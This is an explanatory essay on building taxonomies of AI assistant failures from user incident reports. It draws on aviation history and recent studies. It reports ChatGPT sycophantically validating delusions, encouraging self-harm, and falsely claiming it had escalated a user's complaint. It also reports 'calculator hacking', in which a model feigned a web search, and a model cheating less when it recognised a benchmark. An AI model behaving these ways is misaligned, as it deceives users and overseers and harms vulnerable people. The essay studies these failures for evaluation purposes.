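# Building taxonomies of AI assistant failures from users' critical-incident reports

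## What the critical incident technique is and how users came to do the reporting

The critical incident technique is a procedure for collecting detailed accounts of specific events that went notably well or badly and sorting the accounts into categories. The psychologist John Flanagan developed it in the Aviation Psychology Program of the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. He described it in full in *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954), and researchers have since used it in fields from nursing to marketing.

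AI assistants are general-purpose systems that use language models to answer people or act for them. To apply the critical incident technique to these systems, researchers ask users to describe specific times when an assistant rescued or spoiled something they were doing, then build categories of failure from the answers. They hope to find rare but serious failures that standard tests miss. Most of the evidence on how well the technique works comes from aviation, job analysis and ordinary software, so applying it to AI assistants requires extrapolating from those findings.

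### What counts as a critical incident

Flanagan defined an incident as an observable piece of human activity, complete enough in itself to support inferences about the person who performed it. It was critical if an observer could tell fairly clearly what the act was for and had little doubt about its effects. *Critical Incidents* (Spencer-Oatey, 2013), a compilation of quotations on the subject, reprints a further condition that the behaviour had to be either outstandingly effective or outstandingly ineffective for the aims of the activity. With an AI assistant, a machine performs the act, so the definition has to include more than human activity. The other conditions still apply, and a critical incident is a specific, completed event that made a clear difference, good or bad, to the outcome of an activity.

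The complaint "It is unreliable" does not meet this definition. It may be fair, but it sums up many uses in one judgment and leaves out the task, what the assistant did and the consequence. An invented report that meets the definition might read: "On Monday I asked the assistant to turn my mother's hospital discharge letter into a medicine schedule. The letter says one blood-thinning tablet a day. The schedule said two. She took two a day until Thursday, when the pharmacist noticed." An investigator can check the schedule against the letter, repeat the request, and look for other reports of altered doses.

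An incident can be "critical" without being an emergency. Castillo and Hartson point out in *Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?* that everyday software users also regard lost data or a system crash as critical if it harms their work.

Some problems, however, are not single events. Woolsey, a counselling researcher, found in a study of women's self-actualization that single incidents did not fit into categories, because what had mattered to the respondents was a whole relationship. An assistant that flatters a user's bad business plan over several months could present the same difficulty, because the user may have no single conversation to report.

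### Flanagan's five steps

Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, restates Flanagan's procedure for counselling researchers. It runs as follows:

1. Fix the aim of the activity in a simple, clear statement. For a study of friendship Woolsey began with "social support", found it too vague, and ended by asking for incidents that had significantly strengthened or deepened a bond.
2. Set the plans and criteria: who will observe, which people or activities they will observe, and what makes an event relevant and important enough to count.
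3. Collect the accounts, usually by interview and sometimes in writing.
4. Analyse them by sorting similar incidents into groups and revising the groups until they hold together. Flanagan wrote that this takes "insight, experience, and judgment", and Woolsey calls it the most difficult and frustrating part of the method.
5. Report the findings. The characteristics of the respondents limit the people to whom the results apply, so a reader needs to know who they were.

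The first step, defining the aim of the activity, is difficult for a general-purpose assistant. An altimeter has one purpose, whereas people use the same chatbot for tax questions and bedtime stories. If a researcher asks only for "a time the assistant failed", each user has to supply an aim, and the aims will differ. Experts may not agree on what counts as success even within one use. Woolsey mentions a study of grief in which experts disagreed about whether counsellors should aim at "recovery" or "progress", and anyone studying assistants used for emotional support would probably face the same disagreement.

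The technique still suits open-ended work. In *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*, Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann recommend it for jobs with a flexible or undefinable number of correct ways to behave, a description that also fits what people ask of an assistant.

### Why behaviour, and why good incidents as well as bad

Flanagan preferred factual accounts of behaviour to ratings and opinions based on general impressions. This preference had a practical origin in the armed forces, which had been selecting and training pilots using vague descriptions of the work. According to Woolsey, the lists Flanagan drew from actual incidents proved more helpful. In one wartime study, he asked pilots to recall an occasion in combat flying when they had experienced disorientation or strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt" that brought it on. The pilots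 gave the details, and the researcher could then generalise by comparing many accounts.

Flanagan also used detail to check accuracy, treating full and precise accounts as reliable and vague ones as doubtful. This is only a rule of thumb, since a precise account can still be wrong.

He collected successes as well as failures because he wanted to know what a job requires, meaning the things that had made the difference between the two in a significant number of cases. He kept to the extremes because observers can identify outstandingly good or bad behaviour more accurately than behaviour near the average. As a result, a file of critical incidents contains very little about an ordinary day.

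Software researchers have largely stopped collecting reports of successes. Castillo and Hartson call positive incidents nice to observe but rely on negative ones to find and fix problems. Yet reports of successes can be useful even for a taxonomy of failures. If several users report that an assistant caught a dangerous drug interaction, the researcher learns that people rely on it for that check, and that a missed interaction is a failure worth looking for even if nobody has reported one.

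### From pilots to software users

In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls (The Mobility Forum, *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, 2022). Their companion study in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) covered 270 errors in reading instruments. For that study, they mainly asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or had watched someone else make. Fitts and Jones interviewed fifty pilots individually and another fifty in groups, and distributed printed forms to many more. They took every report anonymously and accepted only detailed facts from an eyewitness or the pilot who had made the error.

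They assumed from the start that instrument design was behind many so-called pilot errors. Their collection shows why many reports can support that view when a single report cannot. One pilot described a copilot who misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet while descending on a dark night, and conceded that the incident "might seem extremely stupid". It might seem so from that report alone, but thirty-six different pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet, and the standard altimeter showed height with three separate pointers on one small dial.

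Castillo and Hartson describe what followed as a series of reversals in who reported incidents. Fitts and Jones had relied on the pilots, Flanagan used trained observers, later researchers went back to users, and the rise of laboratory usability testing then returned the task to specialists. This account is slightly too simple, because Flanagan's method allowed reports from both observers and the people involved, and his own wartime studies drew heavily on what trainees and veterans said about themselves.

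Researchers began applying the technique to software in the 1980s. In *An Evaluation of Critical Incidents for Software Documentation Design*, del Galdo, Williges and colleagues (1986) used critical incidents to collect end users' reactions to online and printed documentation, and presented the results to the system's designers. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the old cockpit questions to compare errors in flying, driving and using computers. The categories for control errors transferred fairly well, but those for reading instruments transferred less well, which suggests that a taxonomy built for another technology may not fit AI assistants.

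Computer networks then gave researchers a practical reason to have users do the reporting. In *Remote Evaluation* (1996), Hartson, Castillo and colleagues observed that users now worked in scattered places where no evaluator could watch them. Castillo's thesis, *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method for Remote Usability Evaluation* (1997), developed and tried out a variant in which users identify and describe the incidents themselves. In the original design, a user who ran into difficulty clicked a "Report Incident" button, which opened a form and saved a clip of the preceding screen activity. Evaluators later turned the form and the clip into a description of a usability problem. A small exploratory study suggested that users could identify and describe incidents after brief training.

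Many AI assistants now have a thumbs-down button that seems to descend from Castillo's. But a thumbs-down without an account of what happened is closer to a general complaint like "it is unreliable" than to an incident report.

### Benchmarks, taxonomies and incident databases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers or outside testers use to score models before or after release. Its designers choose the tasks and decide beforehand what counts as a wrong answer. Testers know how many tasks the model attempted, so they can calculate an exact failure rate, but that rate holds only for tasks like those in the benchmark.

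A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for deciding which reports belong in each. The rules matter as much as the category names, because two people who share only the names can easily sort the same report differently. Fitts and Jones sorted their 270 instrument errors into nine categories. The largest, at 18 percent, covered instruments whose pointers turn more than once across the full range, such as the altimeter.

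An AI incident database is a public collection of AI-related harms, compiled mostly from news reports and submissions. An event tends to enter the database after someone judges it worth publicising. The doubled tablets in the invented report would probably never enter it, and a wrong schedule that the daughter corrected before breakfast almost certainly would not.

### Failure, cause and harm

A report of something going wrong usually mixes what the assistant did (the failure), why it did it (the cause) and how it affected the people involved (the harm). These three vary independently, as three of Fitts and Jones's accounts and the invented one show.

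| Account | Failure | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29, practice landing at night | Pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet | Several pointers on one dial | Aircraft hit the ground short of the runway and lost its nose wheel |
| B-25, descent on a dark night | Copilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet | Several pointers on one dial | None; the other pilot took over |
| P-38, generator out | Pilot set the propellers about 1,000 rpm too low | Needle combined with a numbered window | Aircraft ditched in the water |
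| AI assistant, medicine schedule (invented) | Schedule doubled the dose | Unknown to the user | Three days of double doses |

The two bomber crews made the same mistake with very different results. A taxonomy that classified incidents by harm would separate them and might group the B-29 with the P-38, whose pilot misread a different instrument.

Fitts and Jones did not keep the three entirely apart. Their "reversal errors" are defined by what the pilot did, reading an indication backwards and so making a bad situation worse. Their "errors due to illusions" are defined by a cause, the conflict between bodily sensation and instrument. If a pilot's sense of balance led him to read a bank the wrong way round, the error could arguably go in either category. A list of AI failures has the same problem if it includes invented sources, outdated training data and financial loss as separate categories,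 because one report could fit all three.

Woolsey's friendship study suggests a remedy. After a first attempt at sorting produced dull, indistinct groups, Woolsey rewrote the incident cards with separate headings for the context, the source of the effect, the person responsible and the outcome. The categories that worked were based on the incident itself, with source and context used for finer distinctions.

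Users are better at reporting what happened than at explaining why. *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification* had software users classify their own incidents under a scheme designed for experts, and found them poor at diagnosis. The daughter in the invented case knows what the schedule said and how many tablets her mother took, but she can't tell whether the assistant misread the scanned letter or confused two medicines. If a report form requires her to give a cause, she will have to guess.

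### Two separate questions

Finding the kinds of failure that exist does not establish how common they are. Woolsey advises that including some people of every relevant sort is more important than recruiting a representative sample, because the main purpose of a critical incident study is to cover the subject completely. A researcher who follows this advice for AI assistants will seek out different sorts of users, such as pharmacists, programmers and teenagers, but will have no grounds for treating their reports as representative of all use.

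Fitts and Jones ran into the problem with their own figures. The AT-6, a training aircraft, appeared in 47 of the 270 accounts, more than any other type. But the counts for different aircraft seemed roughly proportional to the time pilots had spent flying them, so the AT-6's high count did not show that its cockpit was the most confusing. Night flights produced 80 accounts and day flights 140, yet Fitts and Jones concluded that errors were somewhat more likely at night, since most flying took place by day. Both judgements required knowing how much flying pilots had done in each case, and that information had to come from outside the reports.

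Of the 524 printed forms returned, only 187 described an error in reading an instrument, a substantially lower proportion than for the question about controls. Fitts and Jones offered two explanations, which could not be distinguished using the forms: pilots might make fewer errors with instruments, or they might often fail to notice such errors or find them harder to remember and describe.

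## When user reports can find failures that benchmarks miss

User reports are most useful for failures that are too rare to show up in a test, or that happen in circumstances nobody thought to test. A user, or someone close to the user, must also be able to recognise that something went wrong. If an ordinary test can reproduce the failure, the test will usually be quicker and will also measure how often the failure occurs.

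### How many prompts a rare failure needs

Suppose an assistant fails in a particular way with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance that all n prompts in a test pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A benchmark of 1,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is still under 10 percent. Testers need about 3/p prompts for a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs at rate p, which is about 300,000 prompts in this case. By the same rule, an assistant that passes all 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1 in 330.

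A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

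The 100 cases help an investigator only if somebody reports them. If one in a hundred affected users reports the failure, ten million conversations yield one report on average, with a 37 percent chance of none.

The formula also assumes that test prompts are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. If no prompt asks the assistant to turn a hospital letter into a medicine schedule, a benchmark of any size will miss cases where the assistant doubles a dose in the schedule.

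### What test conditions leave out

Many benchmarks consist of single, short prompts, but some failures become more likely as a conversation goes on. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations, including some in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts. The models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, and 41.1 percent of the time when given 350 more of the earlier messages.

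Test writers also tend to have a standard user in mind. A question about a new theory of physics may come from a curious student or from someone who has not slept for three days and believes the theory will save the world. Both may send the same prompt, but they need different answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual pre-release tests as a mix of invented prompts and real ones that testers selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial. These tests can stress a model, but they do not represent the people who will use the model.

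A developer can also change an assistant's memory, tools or standing instructions without renaming the model, so a test under one set-up may not describe what users meet a month later. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. They could not separate the effects of changes in use from those of OpenAI's adjustments.

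Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to please and agree. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

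The update combined several changes, including a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their hands-on checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the new version.

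After two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the assistant's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI does not separate what users wrote from what it saw in usage data, so we can't tell from this case whether written reports alone would have exposed the problem.

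OpenAI missed this failure because it was not measuring sycophancy, not because the failure was rare. Sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days, and a modest set of suitable prompts would probably have revealed it.

User ratings, which lack the detail of an incident report, also misled OpenAI. Thumbs-up data probably helped cause the problem, and favourable reactions in the A/B test then helped hide it. A user who is encouraged by an assistant to quit a job might rate the conversation highly at the time but describe it as a disaster a month later.

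### Allan Brooks and the complaint that went nowhere

In May 2025, a long series of exchanges with ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. He came to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. Brooks had no history of mental illness. Fortune (2025) reports that the episode lasted around three weeks and that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped end it.

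Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that the delusion lasted nearly a month, and he begins with what happened when it ended.

Brooks wanted OpenAI to know, so he told ChatGPT that the matter needed reporting immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked whether that was true, it said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, he asked for the status of his report. ChatGPT said that the conversation had several critical flags and was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

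ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged anything.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memories of him. He objected that this was a serious report. Support replied that chatbots can produce false information and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with files of excerpts but got no sign that anyone had read them.

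The false promises show how user reports can reveal failures that are hard to think of in advance. Once someone has thought of this one, a tester can look for it with a few prompts, by asking the assistant to report a conversation and checking whether it claims to have done so. Adler describes another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Two such accounts are enough to justify a category for false claims about what the assistant can do, but not to estimate how often it makes them.

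They also expose a weakness in the method. Brooks tried to report the failure, as a user-reported study asks its participants to do, but the assistant's first answer gave him reason to think the report had already been submitted. A less sceptical user would have believed it and stopped there. Anyone collecting incidents therefore needs a reporting channel that does not run through the assistant, and people who read the reports.

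But automated classifiers could also detect the rest of Brooks's case. Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released earlier that year. According to Futurism, they marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that Brooks was unique. If OpenAI had been running such classifiers on live conversations and acting on the results, it might have noticed the pattern while Brooks still believed ChatGPT and had no reason to complain.

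### Studies of donated conversations

Researchers have since collected the logs of other people with similar experiences. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm or by their relatives. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Journalists had independently checked the real-life events in some of the cases.

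The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, and reduced them to 28. They then used a language model to label every message. On a sample, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9 percent of the time. That agreement is high enough for studying broad patterns but too low for judging a single message.

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and about a fifth implied that the chatbot was sentient or had feelings. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the published results conflict on how often the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in response. One passage of the paper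 gives 17 percent, but a figure in the same paper and a later summary by Moore and colleagues give 33.3 percent.

A complaint written afterwards could hardly be this detailed. But such a case, like the relationships in Woolsey's study, may contain no single incident to report. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which also examined 19 participants' logs, found that users influenced what the chatbot said strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. If that is right, the damage built up over many messages.

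Everyone whose logs were collected had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues warn that several of their labels would also fit harmless conversations. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm for comparison, nobody can tell which of the chatbots' behaviors contributed to the harm.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger collection of 185 reports, without logs, that the Human Line Project had gathered through a web form. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Loss of insight, meaning that the person could not recognise the beliefs as mistaken, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand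 reports. All four reports of a death by suicide were necessarily second-hand. A study that accepts reports only from users will therefore miss some of the most serious failures.

Morrin and colleagues treat their results as early warning signals and draw no conclusions about how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them. That limit is reasonable because the accounts were self-selected and nobody could verify them, but the results still give developers specific behaviours to test.

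### What better tests can now reach

Evaluators can argue that these cases show the weakness of old tests, and that newer tests cover many of the same failures. This is a good argument for long conversations. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, reviews several projects in which researchers simulated conversations with deluded users. In one, by Samuel Paech, every model reinforced the delusions.

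*DelusionEval* uses 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm. At each user message, the model under test received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked that reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86.2 percent of their replies in the selected passages, compared with 15.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Much of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the passages. They chose ones where the conversation had gone badly, and a second attempt at an unusually bad moment will tend to look better. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3 percent. The drop from GPT-4o's 50.3 percent to GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent is still large,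 and is the fairer measure.

Such a test can't show how a model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation, because each new prompt returns to the original transcript. A model that would have calmed the user at message five still receives message fifty from someone whom another chatbot has encouraged for hours. The test was also possible only because 18 people recognised what had happened to them and shared their logs.

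Automated auditing depends less on complaints. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write another. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looked for new kinds. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Models are also less likely to recognise these simulated conversations as tests than they are traditional evaluations. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated traffic as a test, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and nearly 100 percent of traditional evaluations.

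In a retrospective trial, the audit identified "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer, without needing a user complaint first. The forecasts of known misbehaviours were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. In the worst case, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold underestimate to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one.

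OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If the daughter in the invented medicine case had uploaded her mother's discharge letter, the simulation could not have included her conversation. Even if she had pasted the letter in as text, the grader would have had to compare the dose with the letter, and nothing in the conversation would have shown that her mother took two tablets a day until Thursday.

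### Forecasting failures from small samples

Statistical forecasting can estimate the risk of failures too rare for benchmarks to catch, if the behaviour has already been defined. Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, the share of a model's answers that show the behaviour when it answers the same query many times. A query that produces 99 refusals and one set of instructions for a poison has an elicitation probability of 1 percent, although an ordinary test would nearly always record a pass.

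They then ask how bad the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find a and b from the ten highest scores in a small evaluation, then extend the line to a larger n.

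Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1 percent of the time, and the worst in 1,000 produces it 1 percent of the time. Extending the line through those two points gives a rate of about 13 percent for the worst query in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each might have seen no failures.

In experiments on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of cases. That is coarse, but a 900-query test that found no failures would have given the developer no estimate of how bad the rare results could be. The method worked for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect it to work for larger increases but did not test this, and they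 assume that future queries will resemble the sample.

Later work has made the estimates more precise and the rare examples easier to produce. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related approach to 12 models. It uses prompts that make them consume extreme amounts of computing resources, then estimates how often ordinary prompts would do the same. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic transcripts of a chosen rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat a simple baseline, which samples until the behaviour appears and then trains a model on the examples. That baseline needs far more sampling when the behaviour is very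 rare.

All of these methods must start with a definition of the behaviour, and a user report can supply one. Nobody could have forecast how often ChatGPT would invent a complaints procedure until someone thought that it might. Using Brooks's account, an evaluator could write a few hundred prompts asking ChatGPT to report a conversation, measure how often each one produces a false promise, and estimate the risk across millions of users.

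### Where user reports are the wrong tool

Users have little reason to report a failure that gives them what they wanted. If someone asks an assistant how to make chlorine gas and gets a working answer, they won't complain, and the people the gas might hurt never saw the conversation. Adversarial testing and forecasting are far better suited to this kind of misuse than user reports.

Some failures leave nothing for the user to notice. Calculator hacking occurred about 35 times as often as the one-in-100,000 failure in the arithmetic above, yet a user who got the right sum would have had little reason to suspect that the assistant had not run a search. A security flaw in a program that the assistant wrote may go unnoticed for years. Because users do not react to these failures, finding them requires automated checks or expert review of the assistant's work, not a larger survey.

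Reports also arrive too late for harms that must not happen even once. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon cannot wait for the first report of an attack.

User reports also can't establish whether one version of an assistant is safer than another. As with Fitts and Jones's aircraft, the number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how much each version was used, and news coverage can also increase it. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, quoted by Santa Clara University, came from the company's own analysis and could not have come from counting complaints. To compare two versions, an evaluator needs to run both on the same sample of conversations.

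## Designing the collection: whom to ask, when, and what the report must contain

Before collecting reports, researchers need to write down what the assistant is supposed to achieve and which accounts they will accept. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose, so one option is to judge each event by the user's own goal and have the researchers decide which losses matter. The aim might then read, "An assistant should help people do what they set out to do, without causing a loss they had not accepted."

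### The inclusion rule

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures by agents, meaning assistants that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Three of the researchers first read a small set of Reddit posts together to agree on which kinds of post to include. They accepted accounts of a problem with how an agent had handled a task, such as going beyond the request or falsely reporting that it had finished. They rejected general complaints, promotions, success stories, and reports of service outages or of an agent lacking the ability to do something, such as solve a coding problem.

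That rule suits a study of how agents behave when people trust them with work, but it is too narrow for a general-purpose assistant. It might exclude the invented medicine schedule, where the assistant did the task it was given and got it wrong. It also leaves out the successes that Flanagan wanted. A broader rule could accept an account that meets four conditions:

1. An AI assistant took part, and the reporter can say which one.
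2. The account covers one occasion, or a series with a beginning and an end.
3. It describes what the assistant did or failed to do.
4. This made a clear difference, good or bad, to someone's health, money, work, legal position or relationships.

Researchers should test the rule on difficult cases before they start, because two readers can agree on its wording and still disagree about how it applies to a case.

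| Account | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unreliable" | Reject | No event |
| Schedule doubled the dose, and the mother took it | Accept | Specific event with a consequence |
| Daughter corrected the schedule before breakfast | File separately as a near miss | No effect on the outcome |
| Assistant spotted a dangerous drug interaction | Accept as a success | Clear difference for the better |
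| Assistant praised a bad business plan for months, and the user took out a loan | Accept as a series | The loan marks a consequence, though no single conversation does |
| Service was down on the day a tax return was due | Reject | The assistant did nothing |

The separate file for near misses follows a distinction in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems. They use "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, and "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident.

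### Who runs the collection

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes schemes in which people report specific experiences with a system and an administrator combines the reports to evaluate it. The administrator may be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the assistant and can fix what it finds, but it can define the scope too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body knows little beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the assistant, though it can draw press attention or apply legal pressure.

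The administrator also decides who may report. Dai and colleagues suggest that a scheme for ChatGPT could accept reports from users' friends and family. In the medicine case, the person who took the wrong dose never used the assistant, and the pharmacist who noticed the error may not have known that an assistant was involved.

### Open calls

In an open call, researchers invite anyone with a relevant experience to report it. Mittal and colleagues instead analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, which resemble open-call reports in that people chose to write them. An automated classifier found at least one failure in 4,367 of the posts, or 2.7 percent. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had set the classifier to avoid false alarms, and it found only about two-thirds of the failures in a check against human readers.

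Such material is easy to gather, but reading it takes a long time. At a minute a post, one person would need about 2,700 hours to get through that collection. The collection also leaves out most kinds of user. Two communities, one for people who run models on their own computers and one for users of Claude, supplied 57 percent of the posts. The researchers looked for communities about writing, research or office work but found only small and mostly inactive ones.

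An open call cannot give a failure rate without a separate count of uses, and even ranking the categories by number of reports can mislead. The failures that Reddit users mentioned most were not the ones a separate panel had experienced most often, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.03. Only 14 to 17 people assessed each category, so the panel's ranking is uncertain, but the result does not support using the number of posts to measure frequency.

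### Interviews with a sampled panel

Researchers who use a panel can choose whom to ask, such as pharmacists, teenagers or people who rarely post online. An interviewer can also ask for missing details when someone gives a vague answer.

Mittal and colleagues' survey gives an idea of the cost of collecting reports, although it included no interviews. They invited 120 experienced users of agents, and 73 completed the survey for $25 each, taking a median of 42 minutes. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific event that met the definition, so the payments alone came to about $51 per usable incident. Interviews would add staff time, though follow-up questions might have made some of the other 37 answers usable.

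How researchers recruit a panel affects whom it leaves out. In this panel, 45 percent worked in software engineering and 32 percent in research. If researchers draw a panel at random from a known group of users, they can estimate what share of that group has experienced a failure, but not how often it happens per conversation. Small panels give very rough estimates. Mittal and colleagues asked 14 people about leaks of private information, and one had experienced such a leak. Even if those 14 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 34 percent.

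### A report button in the product

Castillo, Hartson and Hix (1997), in *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method at a Glance*, gave the main arguments for collecting reports inside a product. Real users report on real tasks in their usual surroundings, at low cost and without an evaluator present. Their work concerned ordinary software, but an AI assistant product can also attach the conversation, the model version and the time, details that users often can't supply.

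A report button misses people who don't use the product, people who have given up on it, and users who don't realise that anything went wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 logged conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 percent of failures.

Once a developer has built the button, most of the expense lies in reading the reports. The developer also knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate a rate of reports:

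reports per conversation = p × r

Here p is the rate at which the failure occurs and r is the share of failures that somebody reports. Suppose a developer receives 40 reports from ten million conversations, or 4 per million. If users report one failure in ten, the failure occurs 40 times per million conversations. If they report one in a hundred, it occurs 400 times per million. The developer cannot tell from the button reports alone which rate is correct, and an outside researcher usually doesn't even know the number of conversations.

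### Diaries

In a diary study, participants record how they used an assistant each day for a fixed period, including days when nothing went wrong. Researchers can then divide the number of failures by the number of uses to get a failure rate for the participants. Keeping a diary deters people who are busy or ill, and it may make the remaining participants check the assistant's answers more carefully than usual.

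Diary studies are likely to miss rare failures. An expensive study in which 200 people each record ten uses a day for two weeks would cover 28,000 uses. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would have only a 24 percent chance of appearing in it.

For this reason, researchers looking for rare and serious failures should start with an open call or a button, then use a panel or diaries to find out how common each category is. Mittal and colleagues followed this order. They built their categories from Reddit posts, then turned the posts into short scenarios and asked the panel whether anything similar had happened to them.

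The timing of the questions also affects the answers. Prompt reports reduce memory errors but can miss later consequences. An account written on Monday, for example, could not mention the three days of double doses that followed. A collector can take a short report at once and ask about the consequences a week or two later.

### A model form

The form below is for either a user or someone reporting on a user's behalf.

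| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Urgency | Is anyone in danger now, or is the assistant still causing damage? |
| Reporter | Did this happen to you or to someone else? |
| Date | When did it happen, as exactly as you know? |
| Goal | What were you trying to get done? |
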